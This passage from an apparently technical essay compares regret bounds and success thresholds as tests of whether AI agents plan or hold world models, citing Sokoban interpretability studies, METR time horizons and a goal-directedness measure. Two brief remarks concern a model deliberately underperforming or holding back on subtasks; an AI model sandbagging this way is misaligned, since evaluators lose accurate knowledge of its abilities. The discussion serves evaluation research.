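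This premise works better with a regret bound than with a success threshold, provided the comparator has seen only what the agent has seen. As the class of environments grows, it is likely to include some where certain goals are very hard. An unconditional threshold then becomes impossible to meet, and a threshold limited to attainable goals no longer applies to the very hard ones.

A limit on computing time can favor lookup tables over planners, because looking up an answer is usually faster than planning. To exclude tables, the limit must also cover the time it takes to fill them. With such a limit, regret against the best program for a given machine, as Russell and Subramanian define it, seems a better criterion than a fixed success threshold, because on a slow machine there may be no program that meets the threshold. But nobody has proved that the best program for a realistic machine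 is a planner, and for a slow enough machine it won't be. Flint, in the discussion of Wentworth's 2022 post, noted that he could run a very general modelling and planning program on his own computer, connected to sensors and motors, and it would do nothing interesting because it would be too slow.

One could also set the bar above the best policy that doesn't plan. Any agent that clears it must plan, just as a robot that does better than every robot without memory must have a memory. A success threshold is more convenient for this than a regret bound. If agents of some limited size that don't plan succeed at most 60% of the time on average, any higher success rate is evidence of planning, whatever the best possible policy could achieve. To express the same bar as a regret bound, one also has to know $V^*$. If $V^*$ is 0.95, for example, regret must be below 0.37.

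The 60% threshold is hard to establish. On the either-or goals, no threshold can separate planners from non-planners, because the stored switching points already achieve $V^*$. For richer goals, someone would have to define planning precisely enough to identify the programs that don't do it, then prove that no such program of the given size can exceed the threshold.

### Whether the planner must be a separate part

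Wentworth's post defines search as a part of the system that takes in a problem, returns a plan, and interacts with the rest of the system only in this way. The world model is a separate part that the search can consult. He distinguishes this from brute-force search, which lists every action and checks its consequences. He rules out solutions that assume an environment without hidden states, so even a proof that the agents in the theorem of Richens and colleagues must plan would not satisfy him.

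Flint doubted that an agent's world model and planner have to be separate. If an agent builds its model and its plan by gradient descent, making many small corrections that each reduce an error, one could write a program that mixes the two processes. The program would repeatedly sample possible world models and adjust its plan to them, without ever storing a best model. Flint argued that, given enough time, it should arrive at the same plan as the original agent. Another commenter wondered whether modelling would still have to happen independently of planning, with some record of which models were best.

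If Flint is right, success cannot show that an agent has separate parts for modelling and planning. But his program still improves a plan by predicting its results, so it is a planner in the broader sense used here. He conceded that the program would generally need more computation than the original, and suggested trying to prove that the most efficient version must keep modelling and planning separate. Nobody in the discussion had such a proof, which would be a result about computing limits.

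A commenter suggested that the theorem could exclude Flint's example, the nuclear bomb, by requiring actions to be specific to the starting situation. This seems sensible, but it doesn't exclude the agent with stored switching points, because that agent's declarations depend on both the goal and the environment.

It would not exclude natural selection either. The same commenter suggested that DNA might count as a world model and mating choices as extremely short-sighted planning, but suspected that these were the wrong concepts. Flint answered with the example of a computer that sends out robots every day and makes more of the kinds that did best. To speed this up, its designers could train a program to predict how well a robot will do, then search for robots it predicts will do well. The improved system clearly has a model and a planner, added only to save time. This supports the idea that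 efficiency favours planning, but Flint suspected that this is just one architecture among many, the one that human engineers have settled on.

Wentworth's conjecture is only about what is very probable, and one commenter used this to dismiss Flint's example of the program that exploits a security flaw. The commenter argued that hardly any initial state of a computer contains such a program, so a programmer with a world model must have written it. The reply was that a random collection of atoms is even less likely to contain a programmer.

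The disagreement is about how common planners are before anyone tests for competence, which greatly affects the share of passing systems that are planners. If one system in 1,000 is a planner, and every planner passes the test along with 1% of the other systems, only about 9% of the systems that pass are planners. A lower regret bound or a higher threshold would raise that figure only if it excluded a larger share of the non-planners.

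### Looking inside a Sokoban agent

The internals of a trained agent can provide evidence about whether it plans that its success rate cannot. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from 250 million steps of play, and its designers gave it no explicit model of the game. It performs three rounds of internal computation before every move, and each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board.

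Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. To look for plans, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the agent's internal activations for one square. One probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off that square later in the game, and in which direction. Another predicted which direction the agent would come from when it next stepped onto the square. Both did far better than probes given only the board.

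That comparison matters because, as Richens and colleagues point out, it can be unclear whether a probe finds information already in the agent or computes it. These probes had only 160 adjustable parameters each, so they could not have computed much.

The network's predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some examples the network dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. If the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate over the extra rounds of computation. During training, the network began to represent future moves at about the same time as it began to solve more puzzles when given extra time.

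The most direct evidence comes from editing the plans. The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They altered the network's internal state to mark squares on the short route as "never" and the first step of the long route with its direction. They counted a trial as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested each type of edit on 200 levels and, for comparison, made edits of the same size with random probes.

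| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random probes had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the comparison is weakest for the box's route in layer 1. The difference is very large in layer 3. The edit marked only one step of the long route, and in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the network filled in the rest of the plan.

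No behavioural test could have shown that the network forms plans, because a lookup table with the same moves would solve the same puzzles. The table could even do better after standing still for five steps, if it had different entries for that situation. But it would have no unfinished plan to edit, and changing one entry would not change the others. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mostly of selected examples.

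Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined how another network of the same design, from their earlier work, builds its plans. They identified 59 of its 96 internal channels as storing future moves. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the network's solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference is not due only to the number of channels erased.

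The connections between these channels extend a route one square at a time in the direction of the move. They therefore encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a transition model. Obstacles produce negative signals that travel back along a route and erase it, and when two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to strengthen the connections by a factor of 1.4, and a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards then solved a 40-by-40 one. They found the same mechanisms in four more networks.

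They also criticise the earlier probes as predictive rather than causal, because the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Their own figures support this for the agent's movements, where edits based on the channels changed the next move as intended 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits based on probes. For box movements the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%, so the criticism matters much less there. Their results strengthen the case that the network plans, but complicate the idea that it compares outcomes. It seems to take short routes only because these connect to the target sooner, and the researchers could use this to make it take the longer of two routes.

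In October 2026, Du and Chung partially replicated the work of Bush and colleagues in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans, without showing them the original results. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings into which Du and Chung had divided the original work. The agents did best at finding representations of future moves, did less well at changing the network's behaviour through interventions, and did not discover that the network plans from both ends. This is weak support, because Chung is an author of both papers and the language models behind the agents may have encountered the published results in training.

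This shows that training on rewards alone can produce a planner, but not that competence requires one. The networks in the main experiments are all designed to repeat their computation several times before each move, which suits a gradual search. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

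## Which criterion can be checked

Suppose a tester can give an agent goals and run as many trials as necessary, but has no model of the environment. This tester can still check an unconditional threshold. If the agent's success probability on some goal were below 0.9, the chance of 29 successes in 29 independent attempts would be less than

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047,$$

so 29 straight successes support "at least 0.9" at the 95% level. A tester who allows one failure needs 46 attempts. For a threshold of 0.99, it takes 299 attempts without a failure.

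Even competent agents will often fail such a short test. An agent that succeeds 92% of the time meets the threshold of 0.9, but it has only about a 9% chance of succeeding 29 times in a row.

The threshold also applies to every goal in the set, so 1,000 goals require 29,000 attempts. Trying 29 randomly chosen goals once each takes far fewer attempts, but it only supports an *average* success rate of at least 0.9. In practice, an agent's average can be much higher than its success rate on its worst goals. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the language model GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was near one half, but because it always failed on some tasks, it does not meet any threshold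 above zero for the whole set.

### Why regret is harder to check

To measure regret against the best possible policy, the tester also needs $V^*$. Trial and error won't find it, because an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has about $10^{14}$ deterministic memoryless policies to try for each goal. The usual method is to calculate $V^*$ from the transition probabilities, but this is circular if the tester is trying to learn those probabilities from the agent.

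This problem matters less if the tester only wants to know whether the agent has a model. A tester who already knows the environment can compare the true probabilities with those recovered from the agent's choices. But the experiment in a known 20-state environment showed that this comparison doesn't need a regret bound.

Even measuring success on the either-or goals can make the inference unnecessary. In each trial with 50 attempts, the tester sees 50 outcomes of the same move. After 29 trials, the tester can use the 1,450 outcomes to estimate $p = 0.3$ with a standard error of 0.012, without looking at the agent's declarations. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is therefore most useful to someone who has reason to believe that an agent is competent but can't watch it at work.

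An attainable-goal threshold is easier to check when the agent succeeds. If the agent succeeds at least 90% of the time, then some policy can do so, and the goal counts as attainable. If the agent succeeds only 30% of the time, the tester cannot tell whether it failed the criterion or the goal was too hard. Another agent's success could show that the goal is attainable, but showing that it is not would require an upper bound on $V^*$.

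Measured success alone puts some limit on regret, because $V^*$ lies between $V$ and 1. An agent with a success probability of 0.92 has a normalised regret of at most 0.08, but one with a success probability of 0.30 could have a regret anywhere from 0 to 0.70. The tester most needs to know $V^*$ for difficult goals, where it is often hardest to calculate.

Regret against a small class of known policies is much easier to check, because the tester can run them all. The tester can do this for the two policies that each make one fixed declaration, but not for every program that fits on a real computer.

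### Substitutes for the best possible policy

Testers who cannot calculate $V^*$ can use another comparator if they know whether it overstates or understates regret. Suppose the maintenance robot has time either to attempt a repair, which can succeed with probability 0.6, or to look for an engineer, which can succeed with probability 0.7. The robot itself succeeds with probability 0.63.

| Comparator | Its success probability | Robot's apparent regret |
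|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Relaxed problem, with time for both | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Certain success | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Best known agent | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Human who always attempts the repair | 0.60 | −0.05 |

A relaxed problem removes some restriction, so its best success probability is at least $V^*$, and regret measured against it never understates the true regret. An agent that meets a regret bound against this comparator therefore also meets the bound against the best possible policy. However, solving the relaxed problem still takes some knowledge of the environment. (The figure of 0.88 assumes that the two attempts succeed or fail independently.)

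The best known agent can't do better than $V^*$, so comparing with it understates regret. Using both comparators, the tester can conclude that the robot's regret is between 0.03 and 0.28. This range assumes accurate measurements, but picking the best of many agents by their test results tends to overstate that agent's performance, and therefore the robot's regret. If 20 agents each succeed half the time and attempt a goal 29 times, the best result will be about 67% on average. The agent with that result may seem to do better than any policy could.

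Measuring regret against human performance also understates it if the human works under the same conditions as the agent. But people may have tools or information that the agent lacks. If a technician could phone the engineer and succeed 95% of the time, the robot's apparent regret would be 0.34.

A simulated environment with known dynamics allows $V^*$ to be calculated exactly. If the simulation is easier than the real environment, this $V^*$ is too high and overstates the regret of an agent tested in the real one. A harder simulation understates that regret. Testing the agent in the simulation as well avoids this mismatch, but the result may not carry over to the real environment.

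Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this last approach in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a goal square on a grid. The model could see the whole grid, and its moves had no random effects, so a standard search algorithm could find the shortest route. The model chose optimal moves less often on grids that were larger or had more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, which leaves its difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference.

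One test had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of trials with the key present and 75.5% without it. Since the best policy always succeeds here, the model's normalised regret was about 0.29 with the key and 0.25 without it. However, the success rate alone doesn't always reveal this kind of distraction. In another test with a useless key, the model succeeded in 98.9% of trials but picked up the key in 17%, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

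### A model compared with its own abilities

High regret against the best possible policy doesn't show whether an agent lacks ability or fails to use the ability it has. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare each model with the best use of its own measured abilities. They define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{E[R_\pi] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c \in \Pi_c} E[R_{\pi_c}] - E[R_{\pi_0}]},$$

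where $R_\pi$ is the agent's return on the task, $\pi_0$ is a policy that acts at random, and $\Pi_c$ is the set of policies with the agent's level of ability $c$. A score of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than random.

The tasks involve three to five simulated blocks:

- *Information Gathering*: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after taking as many noisy measurements of their heights as the model likes;
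- *Cognitive Effort*: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible;
- *Plan and Execute*: also build the two towers, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces the chosen one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia;
- *Combined*: do the same without being told the heights.

The researchers measure each ability separately. For Information Gathering, they ask the model to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 attempts at the full task, adding errors of this size to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of these towers is the return the model should achieve if it measures as carefully as it did in the single-block test.

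They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short on Information Gathering and the Combined task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and started building without doing so.

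Goal-directedness did not depend on performance alone. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but the two top models scored very high on goal-directedness because they handled the building step about as well as they did on its own. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building on its own but no better than the other models on the full task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. The models' ranking was similar across the four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities would allow.

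A longer conversation might itself make a model less accurate. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length does not fully explain the shortfall.

The method can score a model too high or too low. If a model also holds back on the subtasks, its measured ability is too low, which makes its score too high. If it doesn't understand how the subtasks fit together, its score is too low, although Everitt and colleagues found from the logs that models nearly always understood this. A forum post, *GDM paper*, objects that the measure works only for tasks that split cleanly into subtasks, and calls it mostly saturated, with the top two models above 95% and even GPT-4 above 70%. Harder tasks might make the models' scores differ more again.

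*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language model agents fail, similarly reports that agents that make most individual tool calls correctly, or satisfy most of the constraints on a plan, often fail the whole task. Some of these failures occur because small error rates compound over many steps. The simulations by Everitt and colleagues allow for this by combining the errors from each subtask. The review also suggests that agents are bad at noticing and undoing early mistakes. If no subtask measures that skill, an agent that lacks it would appear to lack goal-directedness.

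### What a high score means

Changing the comparator can reverse the ranking of two agents. If four blocks have heights drawn uniformly between 5 and 10 cm, the tallest two-block tower averages 17 cm and a random one 15 cm. Suppose agent A measures the blocks well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages 16.4 cm, while agent B measures well enough to average only 16 cm and achieves that. Agent A then has a goal-directedness of 0.78 and agent B has 1, although A builds taller towers on average and has lower regret against the best possible policy.

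B's perfect goal-directedness score shows that it uses what it knows, but not that it knows much. To infer that an agent has an accurate world model, a tester needs it to have low regret against the best possible policy. A tester who suspects an agent of deliberately underperforming would learn more from its goal-directedness score. That score is undefined for an agent whose measurements are worthless, because even its best effort is no better than acting at random.

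Normalised regret here is only 0.12 for a random agent, because even a random tower is 15 cm tall. Goal-directedness subtracts those 15 cm as a baseline, so the same agent scores zero.

### Choosing the numbers

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports results at more than one success threshold. It estimates how long a task takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, called the model's 50% or 80% horizon. In late 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 80% the order was reversed, with estimates of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

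METR (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any success probability $\theta$,

$$h\left(\frac1\theta - 1\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting this to the two pairs of figures gives $\beta = 0.85$ for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.58 for Opus 4.5. The curves cross at a threshold of about 0.75, where both models have a horizon of about 46 minutes. Opus 4.5 ranks higher at any lower threshold and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at any higher one.

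These figures illustrate the problem, but they are a weaker basis for ranking the models. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under 2 hours to over 20 and overlapped with the other model's interval. METR also found that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

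The choice of goals can matter as much as the threshold. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Opus 4.5 by only 11%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7, mostly because of five tasks.

A user can sometimes justify a threshold by the stakes. If a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, using the agent is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than 90% of the time. A particular regret bound is harder to justify this way, because a failure is no less harmful to the user when other policies would also have failed. An observer who wants to recover a world model could choose $\delta$ based on the accuracy needed, but deeper goals can compensate for a larger $\delta$, so there is still no single right value.

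If an agent must meet a regret bound on every goal, changing $\delta$ never reverses the order of two agents, because the one with the lower maximum regret passes whenever the other does. Changing the comparator can reverse it. Suppose the best policy succeeds with probability 1 on one goal and 0.5 on another, agent C achieves 0.9 and 0.3, and agent D achieves 0.7 and 0.4. If regret is the shortfall as a fraction of the comparator's success probability, C's maximum regret against the best policy is 0.4 and D's is 0.3, so D is better. Against a human who achieves 0.95 and 0.3, C's maximum regret is 0.05 and D's is 0.26, so C is better.

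The choice of goals also affects average regret, even if the comparator stays the same. If an agent has an average regret of 0.2 on 100 goals, adding 100 easy goals that it handles perfectly lowers the average to 0.1. Nayebi points out that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test, so the easy goals would improve the agent's score without adding evidence of a world model.
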